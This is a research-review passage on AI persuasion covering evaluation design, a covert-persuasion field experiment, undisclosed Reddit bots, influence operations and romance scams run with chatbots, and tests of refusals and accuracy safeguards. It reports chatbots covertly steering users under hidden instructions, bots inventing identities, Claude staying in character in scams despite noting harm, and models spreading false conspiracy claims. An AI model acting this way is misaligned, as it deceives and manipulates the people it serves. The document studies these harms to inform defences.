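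To isolate the effect of tailoring, the test should compare messages written with an accurate profile of the participant, an inaccurate profile and no profile. Participants should also have a chance to take an action that requires some sacrifice. Researchers should contact them again after at least a month.

No test in the table has all six:

| Test | Best instructions and training | Human persuadees | Expert comparison | Tailoring | Behaviour | Follow-up |
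|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's MakeMeSay test | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues' nine trials | Partly: instructions only | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues' benchmark | Partly: two instructions | Yes | Partly: campaign adverts | No | No | No |
| The levers study | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, one month |
| The trials against debaters and canvassers | Partly: instructions only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, about five to ten months |

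The two studies that come closest were research projects, not tests that a developer ran to decide whether to release a model. Together they cover every item, so the methods already exist.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 1,100 people in the control group and 1,100 talking to experts would be enough to detect a 3-point difference between the experts and the model, and three groups of 2,450 for the tailoring comparison could detect a 2-point gain. Paying all 9,550 participants £12 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost about £38,000. Paying experts £140 an hour for 1,100 conversations of 14 minutes would add £36,000, if they never had to wait for a partner.

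Persuasion training, staff and computing would add to the cost, and each further country or subject would need another sample. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can still afford this. Time is the harder constraint, especially for the follow-up, but a developer wouldn't have to delay a release until the follow-up was finished. The effects shrank over time in both the levers study and the trials against debaters and canvassers, so it would be cautious to base the release decision on results from the day of the conversation.

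## Field experiments in ordinary use and estimates for whole populations

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk to a persuasive AI, so the results don't show how often such conversations would happen in ordinary life. A large field experiment from 2026 found that opportunities for political persuasion are rare.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In June 2026, Velez and colleagues began inviting people to use a chat assistant they had built, with web search and voice much like those of ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For four weeks, participants got used to the assistant, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks:

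- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** The assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instructions.
- **One overt conversation (632 people).** These people also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued outright against their view of UBI.

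Under the hidden instructions, the assistant was to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add a sentence or two about UBI, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose UBI because they expected it to make persuasion easy. Many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and it fits into everyday talk about work and money. The researchers also paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

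Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had come across UBI at least once. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It would have had fewer chances to bring up most other political topics, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%.

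| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a yes/no question | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The yes/no question was whether people supported a basic income of $1,500 a month, and neutral answers counted as "no". The covert effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant, and the effect on the yes/no question could easily have been due to chance.

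### Why rare openings are only part of the reason

The covert group's average includes many people whom the assistant never tried to persuade. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those it did reach by dividing the average effect by the share of people reached. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This figure is lower than the 60% who saw any mention of UBI because some mentions didn't argue the assigned side. If the whole effect came from the people reached, it averaged 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD per person (0.068 before rounding).

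Low exposure does not fully explain the weak result, because the people who were reached moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the overt conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

The covert messages were probably too brief to have much effect. The assistant typically wrote 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. An earlier trial on the same platform supports this explanation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which for half of them had hidden instructions to present social media as good for mental health. Compared with a balanced account, the slanted one shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the covert effect on UBI. Hiding the aim therefore didn't prevent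 persuasion when the conversation was about the topic. A company that slants its answers to questions users already ask may have more influence than one that adds brief asides to conversations about other things.

Timing also makes the gap look larger. Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while many people in the covert group had last read about UBI days or weeks earlier. Among people with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, though these people were not a random sample. The overt effect would also have faded, to between 0.05 and 0.14 SD if 14% to 40% of it lasted, as in other experiments. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was very small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

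Weekly surveys showed no sign that influence built up. This is only weak evidence against Barnes's fear of a companion that gradually wins people over, because participants had an average of only two or three conversations that mentioned UBI and had used the assistant for three months at most.

### What could make the real effect smaller or larger

The covert group rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much and used it as often during the study. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers if it tried harder to persuade them.

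Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. UBI has supporters in both parties, so views on it should be easier to change than views on abortion or a presidential candidate. The researchers also paid people to chat and steered them towards economic topics.

Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers kept the instructions restrained to avoid suspicion, and they neither trained the models to persuade nor gave them slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them wary. A determined company with years of access to its users could do more, but it is unclear how much more without anyone noticing.

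### Undisclosed bots on a Reddit forum

University of Zurich researchers claimed much larger effects from an earlier field experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used for one of its persuasion tests. Someone who posts an opinion there can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view, even partly. The only results are in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

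The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. A generic version received only the post. A personalised version also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third version was trained on comments that had previously won deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 replies, used a model to choose the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes.

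| Who commented | Share of comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They also wrote that the personalised version was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risk, because it outperformed 98% of the forum's most successful users, but the evidence is far too weak to support that conclusion.

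The main problem is that nobody randomly assigned posts to human commenters. People chose which posts to answer, and many may have written only a quick line, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16. The bots also made false claims about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that posed as a survivor of statutory rape and another that wrote "as a Black man". A human who invented a relevant life story might also win more deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 of the bots' comments to describe such claims of identity and authority, but this doesn't provide the missing comparison with humans.

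The researchers also excluded 583 of their 1,061 posts because the posts were no longer on the forum. People who engage with replies may be more likely both to leave their post up and to award a delta, which would inflate AI's success rate. If none of the missing posts had produced a delta, the rate across all three versions would fall from about 15% to about 7%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, which is a similar rate of about 8%. Both rates are still above the human rate, so the missing posts can't explain the whole difference.

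The comparison between the AI versions is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. Personalisation added about one percentage point. This is consistent with the small gains in larger experiments, but this experiment was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

The results are also limited evidence about exposure, because people on ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them, which gave the bots a willing audience that a campaign would normally have to find. The draft reports that no user suspected the comments came from AI. But Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts within two weeks, so a platform may still limit an operator who fools readers.

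### Why the researchers withdrew it

The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and did not ask its users or moderators for consent. The moderators said they would have refused. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, feared it would do lasting damage to the forum, which works only if people trust that they are talking to other people.

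The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that people behave differently when they know someone may try to persuade them. They argued that a real manipulator would not ask for consent. Their point about realism is fair, but Velez and colleagues later showed how to study covert persuasion with consent, by warning participants that they may see persuasive material without telling them its topic.

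The university's ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to the moderators, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and at first said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and that the researchers then decided not to publish.

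### What it costs to reach and persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues estimated what it costs a campaign to get a voter to receive a message and accept it.

Two survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans measured acceptance. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates or real campaign adverts. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and a teacher's video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. Whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human made no difference.

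To measure the cost of reaching people, the researchers bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting them to talk to a chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations. In a second round, they offered $1 to anyone who took part. They also priced conversations on Prolific, the survey panel. Dividing the cost of one exposure by its lasting effect gives the cost per persuaded voter:

| Method | Cost of one exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
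|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper than the YouTube advert mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect in real life, while the advert would keep only 1%. That was the lowest answer when they asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real life, where people barely watch adverts. The median answer was 14%, which would put the advert at about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any chatbot. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, the cheapest would cost about $340.

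Assuming chatbots have their full effect in ordinary use is probably too generous, because Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those on Prolific. There is still some reason to assume a larger effect for chatbots, since a person who types replies is at least paying attention. A "persuaded voter" here means someone who supports a tuition policy five weeks later, who may not vote any differently.

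Newer models have improved the odds that people accept a chatbot's message. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots shifted views on tuition about one and a half times as far as the human advocate's video did. If their lasting effect grew in proportion, the Prolific cost would fall from $48 to $32, but people would be no more willing to start a conversation.

The larger obstacle was getting enough people to talk to the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade only 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering payment, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. If 130 million adults saw the advert and the same share responded, the chatbot would persuade about 57,000 of them. A month of YouTube adverts would reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000, which is almost the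 same share of those who see an advert.

Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary campaign methods were easier to scale up. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version published in 2026 keeps that conclusion.

### Ten million voters

A rough calculation combines these findings:

changed answers = voters × share reached × shift per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

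Suppose 2% of 10 million voters, or 200,000 people, each have one overt conversation with a persuasive AI. If these conversations have the 21-percentage-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured, 42,000 people would change their answer. If 14% of the effect lasts, about 5,900 of those changes would remain some months later.

The inputs come from different studies. The 21 points come from Americans' answers to a yes/no question about UBI, recorded straight after the conversation. The 14% comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up of British people who had argued with AI about other policies, and it describes the average shift on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. Changes in yes/no answers may fade differently. Someone who moved from 45 to 55 would change sides again after slipping back just over 5 points, compared with just over 30 for someone who moved from 20 to 80.

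The 14% is also imprecise: the follow-up's confidence interval runs from about 3% to 26%, which would leave between 1,300 and 10,700 changed answers. If the election were one month after the conversations, about 40% of the effect might remain, which would leave nearly 17,000 changed answers.

The 21-point shift also comes from an experiment in which the chatbot argued against each person's existing view. A campaign argues for the same side with everyone, including people who already agree. If half of the 200,000 people already agree, the campaign can convert at most about 21,000, rather than 42,000.

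Even if every changed answer became a changed vote, 5,900 conversions would close a gap of 11,800 votes, or about 0.12 percentage points, and only a few elections are that close.

Exposure makes the most difference:

| Share of voters reached | Conversations | Changed answers straight away | Changed answers if 14% of the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,100 | about 300 |
| 2% | 200,000 | 42,000 | about 5,900 |
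| 10% | 1 million | 210,000 | about 29,000 |
| 50% | 5 million | 1.05 million | about 147,000 |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so exposure matters most only because it is the most uncertain. The immediate shift per conversation was 13 points in Chen and colleagues' first experiment and 21 in the UBI experiment, 1.6 times as large. The share of the shift that lasts could range from 14% to nearly all of it, about a sevenfold difference, depending on how soon people vote. The exposure figures in the table differ by a factor of 500. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that digital content in general varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

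Reaching even 2% of voters would be ambitious for an outsider. At the response rate of the paid Meta advert, showing it once to all 10 million voters would produce about 88,000 conversations, less than half the 200,000 needed. A company that owns a popular assistant doesn't need adverts to start conversations. If half the voters used an assistant with a covert slant and it shifted their answers by 1 point, 50,000 people would change their answer, compared with the outsider's 42,000. But the 1-point estimate is very uncertain. For the same number of users, the experiment's interval runs from 80,000 people moving away from the slant to 185,000 moving towards it, and its participants were paid to keep chatting.

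If a rival also reaches 2% of voters with an equally good chatbot, and both sides find the same number of opponents to convert, neither gains anything. If the rival instead uses professional canvassers, who moved people about half as far as AI did, reaching 2% of voters would win back 21,000 of the 42,000 changed answers. To draw level, the canvassers would have to reach 4% of voters, which would take about 93,000 hours at 14 minutes per conversation. The side with the chatbot would mainly have to find 200,000 people willing to talk to it.

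## Observed use of AI for persuasion, influence operations and fraud

Campaigns, governments and criminals already use AI to influence people. Most of what outsiders know about the covert cases comes from AI companies' reports on customers they have banned. The 2026 reports describe 16 influence operations, most of which reached few real people. As far as the reports show, only one used AI to hold live private conversations with its targets. Fraudsters have used such conversations on a much larger scale.

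### Sixteen influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift public debate while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes nine. OpenAI reported seven more during the year: four in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), two in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and one in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six:

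| Category | Meaning | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | 3: posts praising a Kenyan minister; two Chinese campaigns about US technology policy |
| Two | Several platforms, but no spread to real communities | 3: a French agency's fake news sites; a platform aimed at Malaysian voters; an exiled Iranian opposition group |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | 5: Iranian state bodies; fake news in Bangladesh; a campaign tied to the United Arab Emirates; the Russian network Rybar; a think tank promoted from Russia |
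| Four | Mainstream media | 3: a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic; articles placed in Argentine and in African news outlets |
| Not rated | | 2: Russian state-media newsrooms; a Chinese police programme |

The operators mostly used the models for office work. The French agency had Claude write and rewrite articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. One person in Bangladesh generated at least 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy. The operator in the Central African Republic also had Claude draft staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

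Using AI saved labour but did not bring an audience. In one batch, a user linked to Rybar generated seven posts, six of which OpenAI found on X. The most viewed, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, and the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The Chinese police user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, not necessarily with AI, and that fewer than 150 had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. This fits Simon's view that getting attention is harder than persuading people. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state media already had an audience, as on FM radio.

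The low ratings are weaker evidence about how well AI persuades the people who see its output. Anthropic can often detect an operation while its operators are still preparing it, and it shut down several before they found an audience, which partly explains their low reach. The Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believes it, so a private conversation that won over a government minister would rate very low.

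### Private approaches to chosen people

The operation that used live conversations was aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, the exiled opposition group in the table. According to Anthropic, the operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. Claude then held political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

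The persuaders in the experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, whereas this AI relied on the trust the contacts already had in someone they knew. That might make it more persuasive than a stranger, but Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the contacts changed their minds or did anything as a result.

In another case, which Anthropic classes as surveillance, an operator in China tried to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters there. Claude rated how approachable candidates seemed, drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and advised the operator during the conversations. The candidates' profiles covered money troubles, separation from family and loss of faith in the cause. The operator also picked out people with relatives in Xinjiang. The Chinese authorities could threaten those relatives, so this approach could have moved from persuasion to coercion.

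Other operations targeted officials. OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, that had drafted flattering emails offering paid consulting work to American state officials and policy analysts. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent or answered the emails. The operation tied to the United Arab Emirates profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that either had reached its intended audience.

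The Malaysian platform was much cruder. A Turkish technology company sold it as a way to target voters using census and electoral data for all 222 constituencies. This is microtargeting by district and group. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views, but its own fake accounts generated them.

Operators in these cases wanted to know about their targets as individuals, but the cases don't show that the profiles made anyone easier to persuade. In the large experiments on political opinions, profiles added little to persuasion.

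### Campaigns that text voters

Some political campaigns openly use AI for conversations with voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026, for the US broadcaster NPR) reports that a person almost always writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly 50 by July 2026. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a Democratic-aligned group hired Convos to message more than a million voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race.

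Another vendor, Vector Political, told Javaid it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. It also said 5% to 10% of people reply. Both figures could be right if each person received several texts, or if the company counts only longer exchanges as conversations. These are a vendor's claims, but the rate of one in a hundred is close to the response Chen and colleagues got from their paid Meta advert.

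If the rate is right, the 200,000 conversations in the ten-million-voter example would take about 20 million texts, or two for each voter. A well-funded campaign could send that many, so reaching 2% of voters may be easier by text than through adverts. This estimate optimistically assumes that a second text would get replies from as many new people as the first. Some of the conversations may also be only a complaint from the voter and an apology in reply.

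None of these figures shows that a conversation changed a vote. Showing that would take a randomised trial. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that overuse had spoiled political texting, but that texts could still raise turnout. An effect on turnout would fit the petition experiments, in which most of the extra signatures gained with AI came from people who already agreed.

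Nobody has a full count of the campaigns involved because, according to vendors, their clients prefer not to go public. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a voter is talking to a virtual assistant, which makes some of this use visible. The bots also record what voters care about, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. Even if the conversations persuade few people, they can give campaigns the personal data needed to tailor messages.

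### What people ask chatbots about politics

A company that owns a popular chatbot could try to persuade its users without contacting them first, but users seldom bring up politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data published by Anthropic, found that politics makes up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude, ranking 66th out of 189 topics, next to home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, which is about one in 6,700 of all conversations. In states with primary elections in May, the political share rose by about 20%, from 0.5% to 0.6%.

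These figures cover one company's users, and a small share can still include many people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political questions a week. The estimate comes from an AI-marketing platform working for a public relations firm, and both may gain if campaigns take chatbots seriously.

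Counting recommendations can also miss some influence, because a chatbot can affect a vote through its choice of voter guides without naming a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, but when she asked for links to respected progressive groups and help with strategic options, it pointed her to sources that included voter guides.

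In May 2025, Grok made political claims about South Africa to users who had asked about something else, a rare public example of a company's own chatbot pushing a political view. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. This means that someone with access intended to steer its answers, but it doesn't show that users believed them.

A slant that appeared only when users asked about South Africa would have been harder to notice and might have been more persuasive. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a slanted assistant, about 60% of the effect on their attitudes remained three weeks later. Users who receive a slanted answer to their own question have no obvious reason to complain, so similar cases may have gone unreported.

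### Fraud by conversation

The largest known case of deceptive one-to-one conversation is a network of more than 20 dating apps that a studio in China aimed at Americans and advertised as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. That is over three times as many people as the AI, debaters and canvassers tried to persuade in the experiments comparing them.

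Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 per person. Users had to pay for messages beyond a limit, so the business profited from keeping them talking. Some told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic does not say how much money people lost.

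OpenAI describes a smaller scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men through a fake dating agency. An AI chatbot made the first contact, and human workers then used ChatGPT to keep the conversations going and press for payments. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Even at $10,000 a day, losses would take about 270 years to reach $1 billion, the amount OpenAI's governance framework counts as severe.

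A second network offered to recover money for people whom other scammers had cheated. Judging by its messages, some victims probably lost thousands of dollars each. The FBI warned that it targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

It is hard to tell how much of the damage is due to AI. Romance fraud long predates chatbots, and neither company compares what a network earns with and without AI. OpenAI suggests that targeted adverts were a key reason the Indonesian scam found victims. Totals for reported fraud would not show AI's contribution either, because victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote to them, and some are too embarrassed to report the fraud. A rise in losses might also come from more scammers or bigger advertising budgets.

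### How cases come to light

OpenAI and Anthropic find most of these operations by searching for suspicious use of their own models, and learn of others through tips. Anthropic learned of the radio operation from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and of the Kenyan one from OpenAI. Meta told OpenAI about the articles placed in African news outlets.

Each company sees only part of an operation. In October 2025, the Chinese police user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. If the user had edited the report elsewhere, OpenAI might never have learned that the campaign took place. The user also described teams running Chinese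 models on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them.

Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, so the 16 operations don't indicate how common such activity is. The operators' own records don't reliably measure success either, because an official reporting to a superior has a reason to exaggerate, as does a company selling influence to clients. OpenAI could match some of the Chinese user's claims to public posts, but others concerned offline events that it could not check.

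### The record set against the five routes to harm

| Route to severe harm | What has happened | Largest reported scale | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading millions of voters | Campaigns text voters; covert groups post publicly | Over a million voters messaged in one race | None measured |
| Persuading a few powerful people | Drafted approaches to US officials; profiles of European politicians | Small numbers of chosen targets | No known success |
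| Fraud | Romance scams and fake legal services | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Money lost; total unknown |
| A chatbot's owner steering its users | Grok's claims about South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change | Unknown | None measured |
| An AI persuading people for its own ends | No case in these reports | – | – |

All but the last route have some precedent, though only fraud has clear victims. None of the cases caused harm nearly as severe as the harm that safety frameworks describe.

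The absence of known severe cases is more reassuring the more likely such cases are to come to light. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of severe case has already happened. Hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 1% if such cases become known nine times out of ten, but only to about 8% if they become known one time in five.

Large public campaigns and frauds leave posts, payments and angry victims, so a catastrophe caused by them would probably be noticed. The absence of a known catastrophe is therefore fairly good evidence that these uses of AI have not yet caused one.

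An attempt to use AI to persuade an official could be hard to detect. The official may never learn who was behind the messages, and the AI company may see only polite emails about consulting work. If the official then changed a policy, outsiders would probably attribute the change to ordinary politics.

The effect of chatbots on an election is also hard to measure. Polls could not detect a shift as small as the 0.12 percentage points in the ten-million-voter example, and the public vote count would not show whether a chatbot had caused it.

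## Tests of safeguards against AI persuasion

A capability threshold is useful only if the developer can respond when a model reaches it. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, monitor how customers use it, or warn the people who talk to it. Warnings have the most direct experimental support. In the most successful trials, warnings roughly halved a chatbot's effect on political opinions, but they can also make people resist accurate information.

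### Refusing to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade someone, not whether it succeeds. Researchers instruct one model to argue for one of 600 statements, which range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. A second model plays a sceptical listener, and a third judges whether the first tried to persuade it. Because the listener is a model, researchers can use topics that would be unethical to test on people.

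GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of 100 clearly harmful topics, such as mass murder and human trafficking. It refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training had apparently taught it to refuse to help someone commit a crime, but not to refuse to persuade someone to commit one.

The judging model agreed with human researchers on 84% of messages overall and 77% of those on harmful topics. In one comparison, GPT-4o's rate on harmful topics varied from 56% to 65% depending on which model did the judging. The test can therefore show large differences between models but not small ones.

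FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the test, told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that the companies' newer models then made far fewer harmful attempts. When Kowal and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made attempts on fewer than 10% of the harmful topics. But Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate was about 90% on a low reasoning setting and 25% on a high one. Developers can evidently train models to refuse, but they need to check each new release on every setting they offer.

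The requests in this test state the harmful aim openly. A recruiter for an extremist group could ask for a moving article about a real injustice without mentioning recruitment. A model that refused all such requests could not help journalists and charities write similar articles.

### Keeping the skill but requiring the truth

A model needs much the same skill to talk someone into a conspiracy theory as to talk them out of one, so a developer can't remove one ability without weakening the other. Costello and colleagues tried restricting what the model could say instead. They compared a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, the standard version, and the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate arguments:

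| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it promoted a theory | Fall in belief when it argued against one | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. The accuracy instruction cut the harmful effect by nearly two-thirds, while the small drop in the useful effect could be due to chance. Participants were recruited separately for each version, which makes the comparison a little weaker than a randomised one, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

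Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect.

A user who writes the model's instructions can leave this instruction out, so developers would have to build the restriction into training. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. Even with permission to invent evidence, it promoted the conspiracy theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. Claude's predecessor had refused nearly all the extreme requests in Kowal and colleagues' test, but a model can be strict about violence and still help to spread conspiracy theories.

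Requiring accuracy would probably do less in ordinary politics, where both sides have true facts to use and models may gain little from lying.

### Who checks the facts

In the trials against debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the people being persuaded barely noticed false claims. The conspiracy experiments give little reason to expect people to notice more. When promoting theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and Grok 4 82% of the time, yet they raised belief by 16 and 21 points respectively. Developers therefore have to do the checking, and could have a second model verify each reply before the user sees it. Researchers already use automated fact-checkers to score transcripts, as in the levers study.

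Checking claims one at a time can miss deception, because a model can mislead with true statements by leaving out their context. When the standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, the most accurate quarter of its conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation.

Corrections can also undo some of the damage. After the standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief fell to about 3 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly who had been misled and how. After a covert campaign, there might be no one who knows this.

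### Monitoring, personal data and outside audits

OpenAI prefers to deal with manipulation by monitoring its services after release. The evidence that this works comes mainly from the companies' own reports, which leave out any operations the companies missed. Closing an account also comes too late for people already affected, such as the users of the dating apps that Anthropic found.

**Limits on personal data** would probably do more against fraud than against mass political persuasion, where profiles add little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, point out that the EU's rules on political advertising don't cover chatbots. Those rules require advertisers who use personal data to target people to explain the main reasons why each person received the advert.

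Telling people that a chatbot is adapting to them may make it less persuasive. In the virtual reality experiment on heart rate and pupil size, Wei and colleagues told participants about the hidden measurements halfway through. Ratings of persuasiveness then fell, and the adapting chatbot's lead shrank. However, all participants were told at the same point, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the change.

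Outside audits don't depend on the company's honesty. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors repeatedly send chatbots the same prompts and check whether the answers become more political. Users of their covertly persuasive assistant rated it as slightly more biased, but the difference was too small to make user ratings a reliable way to detect covert persuasion.

Their own experiment shows how hard an audit could be. The assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention, but would need many more conversations to show that the rate had risen above normal. The assistant also argued against each user's view, so its arguments for and against basic income would partly cancel out when averaged across users.

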